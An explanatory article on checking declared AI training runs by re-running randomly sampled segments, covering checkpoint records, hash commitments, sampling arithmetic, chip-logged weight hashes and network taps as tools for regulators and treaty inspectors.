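# Checking declared AI training runs by re-running samples of them: methods, limits and treaty proposals

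## Training steps, checkpoints and what an inspector re-runs

Replay is a way of checking how a developer trained an AI model. The developer declares the code, data, settings and chips it used, and saves copies of the model during training. An inspector, perhaps a national regulator or the other party to a treaty, picks some stretches of the training at random, runs them again, and checks whether the results agree with the saved copies. This takes a small fraction of the computation needed to repeat the whole run, and a developer who cannot predict which stretches will be picked risks being caught for each one it falsifies. Research papers mostly call the developer the Prover and the inspector the Verifier.

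The idea of re-running training steps began as a way to settle who owns a model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a company whose model had been stolen could produce the intermediate states of its training, which a thief with only the finished model lacks. A judge could then recompute some of the steps between them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, turned this into a compliance check for governments and joined it to a scheme in which chips log fragments of the weights they hold. Shavit points out that the new purpose makes the problem harder, because a developer, unlike a thief, knows exactly how the model was trained and might spend more than the original cost of training on a false record to hide a forbidden run.

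### One training step

A language model is a very large formula whose output depends on its weights (or parameters), numbers that start out random. Training changes them a little at a time, and each round of changes is a training step. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published the data, code and intermediate states of a small language model with 1.6 billion weights, so outsiders can inspect the full training run.

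A step begins with a batch of training data. In the main part of the OPEN-1B run a batch was 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens each (words or pieces of words), spread over 48 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. In the forward pass the model predicts every next token in every passage, and a single number, the loss, measures how far off the predictions were. The backward pass then works out the gradient: for each weight, which way and how steeply the loss would change if that weight moved. The chips combine the gradients from their shares of the batch, and the optimizer, which is the update rule, shifts the weights so as to lower the loss. In its plainest form, the one Jia and colleagues use, the rule is

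W(i) = W(i−1) − η · g(i)

where W(i) stands for the weights after step i, g(i) for the average gradient over the batch, computed at the weights W(i−1), and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move.

Large models usually need an update rule that also takes earlier gradients into account. AdamW, the optimizer in the OPEN-1B run, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to compute each update. These averages are called the optimizer state. At that run's settings, a squared gradient from 20 steps earlier still counts more than a third as much as the newest one.

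In the formula, the gradient depends on the current weights, so nobody can compute step 50,000 without the result of step 49,999. An inspector can re-run step 50,000 without repeating the earlier steps if somebody saved the state after step 49,999, because the step needs only that state and the next batch. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a system for auditing outsourced training, point out a limit that follows from this. If the developer tampers with step 500, every later step starts from the wrong weights but is still computed correctly. Re-running step 9,000 therefore doesn't reveal the tampering, and the inspector has to re-run a stretch that includes step 500.

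### What a checkpoint has to hold

The saved state, called a checkpoint, must include more than the weights. Xia and colleagues also store the optimizer's two averages and its step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place in the dataset. If any of these is missing, the resumed training can take a different path even though the weights look plausible. For OPEN-1B, the place in the dataset comprises the number of documents used so far from each source, the number of passes through each source, the exact state of the generator that picks the next source, and the leftover text from a half-filled passage. The optimizer state takes the most space, at 8 bytes per weight in that run's number formats, compared with 2 for the weight itself.

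Engineering problems split the OPEN-1B training run into seven parts. Training resumed from the latest checkpoint each time, and Donaghy and colleagues validated the restarts by comparing the steps that the cluster had run twice. They were re-running their own work, on software they had written to give identical results every time. Ordinary training software does not guarantee this, because chips can round the same sum differently from one run to the next.

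### An illustrative run

In a hypothetical run, a developer trains a model with 1 trillion weights on 100,000 chips. The run has 100,000 steps of 10 seconds each, so it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The developer stores a checkpoint every 100 steps. This divides the run into 1,000 segments, the stretches between stored checkpoints, which last just under 17 minutes each. The inspector has 1,000 chips.

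These figures are invented, but the proportions between steps and checkpoints are realistic enough. The OPEN-1B run took 80,957 steps, with a median of 28 seconds per step in its main stage, and also stored a checkpoint every 100 steps. Its model was about 600 times smaller than the invented one, and its cluster about 2,000 times smaller.

An inspector with a hundredth of the developer's chips needs at least a hundred times as long to repeat the same work, assuming the work spreads over the smaller cluster without losing efficiency. Re-running one segment would take about 28 hours and the whole run more than three years, so sampling is the only practical option.

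### One replay, from commitment to verdict

The developer first has to record its account of the run so that any later change can be detected. It does this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. The developer can therefore hand over the hash of a checkpoint today and the checkpoint itself next month, and the inspector can tell whether the file has changed. Handing over the hash early is called a commitment. It reveals nothing useful about the checkpoint unless someone can guess the contents and test the guess against the hash. Xia and colleagues prevent this by mixing 256 random bits into each commitment.

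In the invented run, the developer would commit to its code, settings and data before step 1, and then to every checkpoint. Instead of sending a thousand hashes, it can hash them in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and so on until one string remains, the root of a Merkle tree. A short chain of hashes is then enough to connect any one checkpoint to the root. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the training that scientists report, puts such a root on a shared ledger after each pass through the data. These commitments are not evidence that the training took place, because a developer can commit to fabricated checkpoints as easily as to real ones.

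The segments to re-run must be chosen at random after the developer commits to its training record, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could compute those segments honestly and fabricate the others. *SciCheck* takes its randomness from a value that does not exist until the developer has committed, such as the hash of the next block on the ledger. The protocol of Xia and colleagues uses the first value that a public randomness service emits after the commitment, though their working prototype used random numbers from the auditor's own machine.

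Suppose the draw selects segment 412, which covers steps 41,101 to 41,200. The developer provides the checkpoint saved after step 41,100 and the batches for the next hundred steps. The inspector hashes these files and compares the hashes with the commitments. If they differ, the developer has changed or lost part of its record, and there is no point in re-running the segment. If they match, the inspector loads the checkpoint, including the weights and optimizer state, onto its chips and runs the hundred steps with the declared code, in the declared order.

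The inspector now has its own version of the state after step 41,200 to compare with the one the developer declared. If the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, the two must be identical. Otherwise the inspector needs a tolerance, the largest difference it will accept. Jia and colleagues measure the distance between the two sets of weights and require it to stay below a threshold. *SciCheck* divides that distance by how far the weights moved during the segment, so the same gap counts for more when the weights moved less.

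If the states match, segment 412 passes the check. The evidence for the other 999 segments is only statistical, and it grows stronger with each further segment that passes. A mismatch could mean that the declaration is false or that there was an innocent difference in hardware or software, which the inspector must rule out before accusing anyone. If the developer refuses to hand over the files, Shavit would treat the refusal itself as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

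Xia and colleagues ran this whole sequence on the fine-tuning (further training) of a model with 7 billion weights. A random audit rejected a false report of how much the weights had moved in a step, and checks aimed at particular steps rejected false loss figures and skipped updates. In separate experiments, they reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion weights. This is decent evidence that the procedure works as described. But their fine-tuning method changes only a small set of added weights, and their auditor may look at everything, which few developers of leading models would allow a rival government to do.

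### Rules that replay could serve

The simplest candidate for a treaty rule is a cap on training computation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use such a cap as a test case, partly because the size of a training run sometimes serves as a proxy for the risk from the resulting model. Replay makes it hard for a developer to understate the total. A developer who did 150 steps between two checkpoints and declared 100 would be caught if the inspector drew that segment, because replaying 100 steps from the first checkpoint would not reproduce the second. Replay would not catch a developer who reported one long run as several short ones, each starting from the final weights of the last, because every segment would replay correctly. Shavit would close this gap by requiring every run to start from random weights that a known generator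 produces from a short seed, so that the inspector can check them.

Re-running samples can also help check rules on training data. If the developer secretly trained on banned material, replaying the declared batches should produce different weights from the declared checkpoint. If the declaration is true, the inspector can search the declared data for whatever the rule forbids, such as code that exploits security holes. Sampling works best for violations that run through much of the training. A single bad batch in the hypothetical run affects only one of its 1,000 segments, so an inspector who re-runs ten segments will probably miss it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accordingly say their methods should be able to verify a rule about 90 percent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it.

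A third use is licensing. An authority approves a recipe before training starts, the developer commits to it, and replay tests whether the run followed it. The recipe might fix the mix of data or the share of steps that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Shavit also imagines conditional rules, such as a cap on a model's score on some benchmark if it has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code.

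In all these cases the inspector gets the evidence late. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement proposals, distinguishes chip monitoring, which catches a forbidden workload while it runs, from audits of declared training, which catch a false declaration afterwards. Three of the eight proposals it compares include re-running declared workloads. Regular commitments could shorten the delay. If the developer hands over a root after each pass through the data, the inspector can start drawing segments before the run is over.

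### Three questions to keep apart

Baker and colleagues base their account of AI verification on three questions: whether the declared computation happened, whether it was allowed, and whether there was any other computation. Replay directly addresses only the first.

A developer can pass every replay and still break the rules by declaring a run that contains prohibited biological sequence data. Detecting this requires other checks, such as searching the data or testing the finished model for dangerous abilities. Replay supports these checks by assuring inspectors that the data and model they examine are the real ones. Without it, the developer could submit harmless substitutes.

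The third question is what the developer left out. If the cluster in the invented run was available for 30 days, the declared run accounts for 11.6 of them, and re-running it cannot show what the 100,000 chips did during the other 18.4. Baker and colleagues divide this question further, into undeclared work in data centers the inspector knows about and work in data centers it does not know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) does not cover the rules themselves or whether declared workloads obey them. Treaty proposals tend to need answers to all three questions. The draft text *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the re-running of declared workloads under an article that also provides for continuous on-site verification of total chip use.

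A developer trying to evade inspection would exploit whichever question the inspector is worst at answering, so strength on one does little to make up for weakness on another. But the answers also support each other. Scher and Thiergart describe an argument in which a data center lists its workloads, a verifier re-runs some of them, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. That subtraction is only as reliable as the declared figures, and replay is one way to test them. Forging a training record may also take a great deal of computation, and an inspector who can account for nearly all of a developer's chips has limited how much computation could have gone into forgery.

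## The record a developer must commit to before any check

An inspector can re-run a segment of a training run only if the developer has kept everything that determined its result. Shavit divides these records into the settings (including the random seed and the loss function), the batches of data in the order the run used them, and the checkpoints. These determine the calculation mathematically, but repeating it exactly on real chips takes more detail, because the order in which chips add numbers affects how they round them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft on how rival states could check each other's data centers, lists what an exact repeat requires: the chip model, the software versions and any custom low-level code, how the developer split the work across chips, and the batch size. Cankaya compiled the list for inference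 (running a finished model), but a training step depends on the same things.

| Part of the record | What the inspector does with it |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Starts the first segment from them. If they come from a known generator and a short seed, the inspector can produce them independently. |
| Code, settings and library versions | Rebuilds the same program. Even a library update can change the rounding. |
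| Data order | Feeds in the same batches in the same sequence. |
| Random seeds | Repeats the random choices made in training, such as which parts of the network to switch off during a step. |
| Layout of work across chips | Adds up partial results in the order the cluster used. |
| Checkpoints | Loads one as the starting state and compares the next with its own result. |
| Loss logs | Compares the loss at each re-run step, and scans the rest of the run for oddities without re-running it. |
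| Chip identities | Matches the chip model to its own hardware, and the serial numbers to a registry of who owns which chips. |

Some of this record changes during the run. Meta's Llama 3 training, on 16,384 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* converts into roughly one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate the invented run, with 100,000 chips over 11.6 days, would stop about 550 times, or once every half hour. When training resumes, spare chips may have replaced the broken ones, so the developer has to log every restart, every replaced chip and every change of settings as it happens. The developer would want frequent checkpoints anyway to avoid losing work, but the inspector also requires it to keep the old ones.

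### Storing the checkpoints

With AdamW, a checkpoint holds each weight and its two running averages. At 32-bit precision, these three numbers take 4 bytes each, or 12 bytes per weight. The invented model has a trillion weights, so one checkpoint takes 12 terabytes (TB), and 1,000 checkpoints take 12,000 TB, or 12 petabytes (PB).

Disks for this are cheap by the industry's standards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* gives a price of about €500 for a 28 TB hard drive in early 2026. At that price, a single copy of 12 PB would take about 430 drives and cost about €215,000, excluding spares, servers and power. The same paper estimates that storing everything a 100,000-chip cluster sends to its users in a year would cost about €22.5 million, under 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

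Writing the checkpoints could cost more than storing them if chips sit idle during each save. If all 100,000 chips stopped while the cluster saved a 12 TB checkpoint, the save would have to finish in under 10 seconds to keep the loss below 1 percent of each 1,000-second segment. A well-built system avoids most of the wait by copying the checkpoint into nearby memory and writing it to disk while training continues. The checkpoint is only 120 megabytes per chip when spread evenly over the cluster.

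The spacing of the checkpoints also sets the smallest piece of work an inspector can check. For the invented run, with an inspector who has 1,000 chips:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Disk cost | Average write rate | Time to re-run one segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.2 PB | €21,000 | 1.2 GB/s | 11.6 days |
| 100 | 1,000 | 12 PB | €215,000 | 12 GB/s | 28 hours |
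| 10 | 10,000 | 120 PB | €2.1 million | 120 GB/s | 2.8 hours |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,200 PB | €21 million | 1,200 GB/s | 17 minutes |

A developer can get much of the benefit of the bottom row with about as much storage as the second. After every step it hashes the full state and keeps only the hash, as the OPEN-1B developers did in their run. A hash is 32 bytes, so 100,000 of them take 3.2 megabytes. If the inspector asks to check step 41,150, the developer loads the checkpoint saved after step 41,100, re-runs 49 steps on its own cluster in about eight minutes, and hands over the resulting state. The inspector confirms that this state matches the hash from the original run and re-runs a single step, which takes 17 minutes instead of 28 hours. When a whole segment fails to match, the inspector can use the hashes to find the step at which the two calculations first differed.

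A developer can regenerate a state it hashed only if the training is exactly repeatable. If its chips round differently on each run, it has to store more checkpoints or accept slower checks.

Under Shavit's proposal, the developer keeps its checkpoints until the inspector has looked at them. Baker and colleagues suggest saving programs for longer, since better analysis methods may later expose what today's inspectors miss. The chance of later detection might also deter cheating. Keeping the record for some years looks affordable at €215,000 for the run.

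### Committing to all of it with one hash

A Merkle tree lets the developer commit to the whole 12 PB record by sending only a 32-byte root, which avoids handing the data to a rival and spares the inspector from storing it.

Suppose a developer's record has four files, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It joins a and b end to end and hashes the result to get ab, then does the same with c and d to get cd. It joins ab and cd and hashes them to get the root, and sends the inspector only the root at this stage. When the inspector asks for file C, the developer sends C together with d and ab. The inspector hashes C to get c, joins c and d and hashes them to get cd, then joins ab and cd, hashes them, and checks that the result equals the root.

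If the developer has altered C, the calculation gives a different root. Inventing values for d and ab would not help, because the developer would have to find two inputs with the same hash to get the original root. The inspector sees only hashes derived from A, B and D.

The evidence needed to open one piece grows by only one hash each time the record doubles in size. If the developer cuts its 12 PB into one-megabyte pieces, there are 12 billion of them, and connecting any one to the root takes 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte. The inspector can therefore check one batch of data or one slice of a checkpoint without handling the rest. The tree also fixes the order of the pieces, so the developer can't move batch 500 to position 600 afterwards.

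Short entries need protection from guessing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that an inspector who holds hashes of text a model has sent out could recover any meaningful passage of fewer than about seven tokens within a month, using a specialized chip that tries 200 trillion guesses a second. By the same reasoning, a loss value with four decimal places could be guessed almost at once, because it has so few possible values. The random bits that Xia and colleagues add to their commitments prevent this, provided each entry has its own random bits and the developer reveals them only when the inspector opens that entry.

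### Timing the commitments

A root commits the developer to a record only once the inspector has it. A developer that hands over a single root after the run ends has had the whole run, plus any delay afterwards, to construct a consistent false record. If it has to hand over a new root at every checkpoint, it must settle each part of the record within about 17 minutes of the last.

Shavit would go further and have the developer commit to its settings and data batches before training starts, with the chips logging the hash. Because nobody knows at that point which weights the run will produce, the developer can't search for an innocent dataset that seems to lead to them. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it goes, since that data does not exist at the start.

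A commitment shows that a file existed by a certain time, but not that the developer made it recently, so a cheat could prepare false checkpoints months ahead. Baker and colleagues sketch a remedy in which the inspector supplies a random value during the run and the developer must use it in the calculation, for instance as a seed. Any result that depends on the value must have been computed after the inspector supplied it. A random value at the start of a segment and a commitment at the end would then show that the work was done between two known times, though the developer would have to let an outsider influence its training slightly.

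If two governments cannot agree on an outside source of randomness for the draw that follows the commitments, they can generate their own. Each side picks a number and gives the other a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. If either side chose its number at random, the other cannot steer the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* uses this coin-flip protocol to fill spare fields in network traffic, and it would also work for choosing segments.

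### What the developer's own logs prove

A record that the developer writes itself is enough for replay. Researchers have replay working, at least on small models, and it doesn't require the inspector to take the developer's word. But even if every replay passes, that doesn't show that the computation ran on the declared cluster or in the declared week, or reveal a run that the developer left out. To connect the record to physical machines, the inspector needs evidence from the machines.

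### Hashes logged by the chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal would collect that evidence from the chips that do the training. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice of the weights, called a shard. At random moments the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, briefly freezes the chip, copies the shard to storage that the developer controls, and computes the shard's hash. A developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspector trusts, in which case the chip waits for a receipt before continuing.

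Later an inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads out the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching shard and the declared run it came from. Replay then tests whether that run really passes through weights that contain the shard. A chance match is practically impossible, since even a million weights rounded to one bit each could take 2^1,000,000 different values. If the developer can't produce a run, the inspector has probably found an undeclared one. The scheme also burdens the developer with keeping records of its small runs, because an inspector can't tell from a single shard how large the run was.

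Catching a very large run takes few inspections. In Shavit's example calculations, each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 69 percent of the chips would log at least one during the 11.6 days of the hypothetical run. If the developer hid the run, an inspector who checked four chips at random would have about a 99 percent chance of finding a trace of it. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

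How much the logging would slow the developer's training is harder to judge. If 100,000 chips each log every ten days, a chip pauses every 8.6 seconds on average, or about once per training step in the invented run. Chips that train together wait for one another, so pauses of a tenth of a second each would slow the whole cluster by about 1 percent. Shavit acknowledges that the freezes may become expensive but gives no measurements.

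Under this scheme, the inspector must trust the chipmaker, which signs the firmware, and trust that nobody has opened the chip and altered it. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's built-in protections, and relies on inspectors to spot the damage. This trust is plausible between a regulator and a company, but much less so between two governments if one suspects that the other's chipmaker has left a back door in the firmware. A chip also cannot easily distinguish AI training from, say, climate modeling, so Shavit would have to exempt some chips. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

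Nobody has built the logging firmware, but Nvidia once used similar firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips, so compulsory firmware has a precedent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and classed the logging as technically plausible but without a working prototype. It cites an estimate that mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to be in enough chips.

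### Hashes taken from network cables

Inspectors who don't trust the chips can monitor network traffic instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a device that hashes all traffic on a data center's connection to the outside world, while the developer stores the traffic. When the inspector later asks about a particular hash, the developer has to produce the data behind it, and the check takes place in a secured room that lets out only the result.

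The design tries to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. The inspector relies on its own hash processor, which the developer worries might leak secrets. The cable that carries the hashes therefore runs through a passive splitter, a piece of fused glass that sends the same light down two fibers. The developer receives an exact copy of whatever the inspector receives, recomputes the hashes from its stored traffic, and checks whether anything else was sent. The developer also re-sends the hashes on its own schedule, so that the inspector's device cannot signal through their timing, and another splitter lets the inspector confirm that the hashes arrived unaltered. Both sides can test the splitters, but they still have to rely on guards and physical inspections, because a single hidden cable or radio link would defeat the arrangement.

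The hashes prove that particular data crossed a particular cable by a particular time. They don't show computation inside the building unless its results come out. The hashes don't correspond neatly to files, so in Cankaya's version the developer lists which hashes belong to which file, and the inspector checks each entry in the list when the developer reveals the data.

Recording traffic on a cluster's outside connection suits inference much better than training. An inference cluster sends its useful output to users through that connection as text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* puts the outgoing traffic of 100,000 chips at 40 gigabytes a second, even with a very wasteful format. A training cluster takes in data and sends out finished weights, but in between, its chips exchange gradients with each other inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues put the traffic at a single server at about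 100 gigabytes a second. A training cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight to a server, would have 12,500 servers, and at that rate they would together carry about 30,000 times as much traffic as the inference cluster's outside connection. Storing all of it is impractical, since Baker and colleagues calculate that one tap inside a cluster would fill a 1 TB drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. The recording device would have to sample at random or process data on the spot.

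Training traffic is also harder to interpret than inference traffic. A prompt and its answer can be read directly, but a block of gradients means little without the weights and batch that produced it. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to determine from internal traffic whether a cluster ran only its declared code. According to Cankaya, a monitored zone for inference could be as small as a few hundred chips, whereas training needs either a zone around the whole cluster or taps on its internal networks. Runs that span several data centers are even harder to monitor because their gradients travel over long outside links that are hard to secure.

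Checkpoints may be the most promising training traffic to hash. The hypothetical run writes 12 gigabytes a second on average, less than the outgoing traffic in the inference example. A tap on the storage network could also tie each declared checkpoint to a place and time. Cankaya expects taps on storage links to need random sampling too, because those links are very fast.

As of 2026 the device exists only as a design, though its parts have been used for years in other settings. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, used 60 commercial devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic in Frankfurt, and researchers have removed hidden signals from traffic at 100 gigabits a second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* reports a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits a second, and estimates that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The engineering firm Amodo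 Design is still investigating whether glass splitters can tap internal networks at the speeds of current links. Cankaya suggests starting with checks on inference and relying on audits of finished models until the methods for checking training are ready.

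## How many segments to re-run, and what it costs

Once a developer has committed to its record, the inspector must choose how many segments to re-run. Each one takes chip time, so the inspector wants the smallest number that is still likely to catch a developer that cheats. That number depends mainly on how much of the run the developer would have to falsify to achieve its aim.

### The basic formula

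Suppose that a share f of the segments is false and that the inspector re-runs n segments chosen at random. Each draw has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment. The developer escapes only if every draw does, and the chance of that is (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching the developer is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The formula assumes that a false segment always fails when the inspector re-runs it, so it does not cover records built to pass replay.

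If a tenth of a run's segments are false, re-running ten segments chosen at random has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, chance of including at least one false segment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for its audit system, which lets customers check a cloud company's fine-tuning. In its example, the company has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks of work, and the customer re-runs ten blocks, or 1 percent of the total.

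For a 95 percent chance, the number of draws n must satisfy (1 − f)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f for small f, the inspector needs about 3/f draws. A 99 percent chance requires about 4.6/f.

| False share of the run | Draws for 95% detection | Draws for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
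| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not include the length of the run, so a run with a million segments needs no more draws than one with ten thousand. Checking therefore takes a smaller share of the run's compute as runs grow. Some protocols instead fix the share of the run to re-run, as *OVIG* (2026) does for outsourced training. At a share of 1 percent, a run with 100 segments would get one draw, which has a 10 percent chance of catching a developer who faked a tenth of the run. A run with 10,000 segments would get 100 draws, which would almost certainly catch the same fraud.

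The formula also allows the inspector to draw the same segment twice, which would be a waste. If the run has N segments, of which k are false, and the inspector never repeats one, the exact chance is

P = 1 − (N−k)/N × (N−k−1)/(N−1) × … × (N−k−n+1)/(N−n+1)

Each genuine segment drawn leaves fewer genuine ones behind, so the next draw is slightly more likely to find a false one. This effect is tiny when the sample is a small part of the run, but becomes large as the sample covers more of it. Xia and colleagues apply the exact formula, which accounts for this, to a run of 200 steps with ten drawn. The chance of detection is 5 percent if one step is false, 23 percent if five are, and 41 percent if ten are.

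*SciCheck* tests the formula on very small models, with at most about 500,000 weights. The cheater in these experiments trained honestly at first, then stopped and filled the rest of the record with copies of the last real checkpoint. With ten segments drawn and a tenth of the record fake, at most 35 percent of such runs should pass under the formula, and 31 to 49 percent did. With three tenths fake, the limit was 3 percent and the measured rate was 2 to 4 percent. With half fake, the limit was 0.1 percent and no runs passed.

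The worst result came from an image model, where 22 of 45 fake runs (49 percent) passed, against an expected 30 percent. In 21 of the 22, the inspector drew no fake segments. In the other, the inspector drew the segment in which the cheat had stopped training. The cheat had honestly computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and the error stayed within a rather loose tolerance. So the formula holds up fairly well, but a partly fake segment can pass a check that would catch an entirely fake one.

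### Drawing while the run is still going

If the developer hands over commitments regularly, the inspector can start checking early. But if the inspector has announced that it will check 30 segments and has drawn all 30 by the middle of the run, the developer knows that nobody will check the second half. *SciCheck* lists this weakness of a fixed total among its limitations and suggests giving every segment the same independent chance of selection instead. In the hypothetical run, a 26 percent chance per segment would catch a developer with ten false segments about 95 percent of the time. The inspector would re-run about 260 segments on average but could not know the exact number beforehand.

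Jin and colleagues also prefer to check after training is over. Checks during the run reveal how often the inspector looks, and perhaps which parts it favors, so a cheater can adjust. The drawback of waiting is that a forbidden model would already exist by the time anyone checks how it was made.

### Whole segments or single steps

The hypothetical run has 100,000 steps in 1,000 segments. Suppose the developer falsified 1,000 steps (1 percent) and packed them into as few segments as possible. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the inspector has to re-run 258 segments, roughly a quarter of the run. If it checks single steps instead, it needs 298 steps.

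| Steps in each piece | Pieces in the run | Pieces to re-run | Share of the run re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 258 | 26% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 298 | 0.3% |

The number of pieces barely changes over the last three rows, but the pieces get shorter, so the work falls almost in proportion to their length. On the inspector's 1,000 chips, re-running single steps would take about three and a half days, and re-running whole segments would take about ten months.

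Re-running whole segments works better if the developer scatters its cheating. If each of the 1,000 segments contained one false step, re-running the 100 steps of any one segment would expose it. But Jin and colleagues expect a developer who understands the check to concentrate its changes in as few blocks as it can, and the table is based on the same assumption.

Checking a single step requires the developer to regenerate the state before that step and the inspector to compare it with a hash from the original run. Without the hash, the developer could compute a convenient starting state after learning which step the inspector had chosen.

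Step-level sampling moves much of the work to the developer, who has to repeat an average of 49.5 steps from the last checkpoint to reach each chosen step. For 298 requests, that is about 14,750 steps, which is nearly 15 percent of the run, or 41 hours on all 100,000 chips. Saving a checkpoint every ten steps would reduce this to about 1,340 steps, or 1.3 percent of the run, but the extra disks would cost roughly €1.9 million. The disks are cheaper than repeating the additional steps if an hour on one chip is worth more than about 50 cents, ignoring the cost of writing ten times as much data during training.

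Regenerating states requires exactly repeatable training, but some models contain a few layers whose operations have no repeatable version on some chips. Jin and colleagues put such layers into separate blocks and save those blocks' state every time, so the rest of the model can still use sparse checkpoints.

An inspector can also do the regenerating itself, by running training forward from the stored checkpoint to the chosen step. Xia and colleagues' audit does this and also checks the steps in between. For a 200-step run with five skipped updates and a checkpoint every five steps, they calculate that ten random draws have a 23 percent chance of hitting a skipped update. Including the steps between the checkpoint and each drawn step raises the chance to 55 percent.

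The extra coverage takes time. In one audit of a 100-step run on a model with 7 billion weights, the inspector drew ten steps and found a false one at the eighth, after re-running 34 steps. This took 145 seconds, about 40 percent as long as the training. Loading a checkpoint took about a tenth of a second and re-running one step about 3.6 seconds, so re-running steps took up nearly all the time. Checking a short run takes a larger share of its training time because the number of draws does not shrink with the run.

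Jin and colleagues divide the work even more finely, by layers as well as by steps. A block might cover four of the model's layers for eight steps, and the developer records the numbers that pass between neighboring blocks. The customer can then check a block inside a secure processor too small to hold the whole model. The recording slows training, and finer blocks slow it more. For a model with 14 billion weights, blocks of two layers by four steps made training 28 percent slower and took 30 seconds each to check. Blocks of four layers by sixteen steps reduced the slowdown to 11 percent but took two minutes each to check.

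### Sampling chips

The same arithmetic gives the number of chips to inspect under the scheme in which chips log hashes of the weights they hold. Here the inspector is looking for a hidden run, and Shavit replaces the false share f with the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of it:

f = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−rM))

The first part is the share of the developer's chips that the hidden run must have used, where H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the developer owns. The second part is the chance that a chip in the run logged at least one snapshot since the last round of inspections, when it logs r snapshots a day on average and rounds are M days apart. The inspector then needs ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f) inspections in total, spread over the rounds during the run.

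A training run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take ten of Nvidia's H100 chips about a year. For a developer with 1,000 chips, that is 1 percent of the stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and inspectors come monthly, a chip used in the run has a 95 percent chance of holding one. Shavit calculates that a 90 percent chance of detecting the run would then require 243 chip inspections a year. If the developer had 100,000 chips, the same run would use only 0.01 percent of them, and the number would rise to about 24,300. Detecting a run about 30 times larger, at roughly 10^25 operations, would take that developer's inspectors 771.

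This formula gives the estimate of 232 inspectors for the whole world, assuming 10 million chips and 1,000 inspections a year per inspector. Shavit also assumed chips three times as fast as the H100, which tripled the number of inspections to 232,000. Faster chips make a run of a given size easier to hide because fewer of them can do it in the same time. Under a rule with a fixed threshold, the number of inspections needed would therefore rise every few years.

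A developer would do little to avoid detection by running fewer chips for longer, because each chip would go through more rounds of inspection. In Shavit's calculations, the chance of detection falls by less than 5 percent even if the run takes 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

A snapshot from the first part of a run is not evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the cap. Shavit's numbers therefore apply only to runs of at least twice the threshold, and an inspector who wants to catch smaller violations has to set the threshold lower.

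### Random choice and choice by suspicion

An inspector could re-run the segments that look odd instead of a random sample. Jia and colleagues re-ran the segments in which the weights had changed the most. This works if the cheat leaves a jump between two checkpoints, but a careful cheat can predict which segments will be checked and keep those ordinary.

Xia and colleagues measured how many draws an inspector needs when sampling favors suspicious steps. They scored every step by how unusual its change in loss and its weight update were, and called the top 15 percent suspicious. Four fifths of the draws came from that group and the rest from the remaining steps. They then sabotaged five steps in a 200-step run on a 7-billion-weight model. When they quadrupled the learning rate at those steps, three of the five landed in the suspicious group, and the inspector needed 19 draws for a 90 percent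 chance of hitting a sabotaged step, compared with 74 draws at random. They also ran three trials in which they skipped the weight update at those steps instead. In two of them, the suspicious group contained none of the five, and the inspector needed 92 draws, more than at random. In the other, it contained one, and the inspector needed 33.

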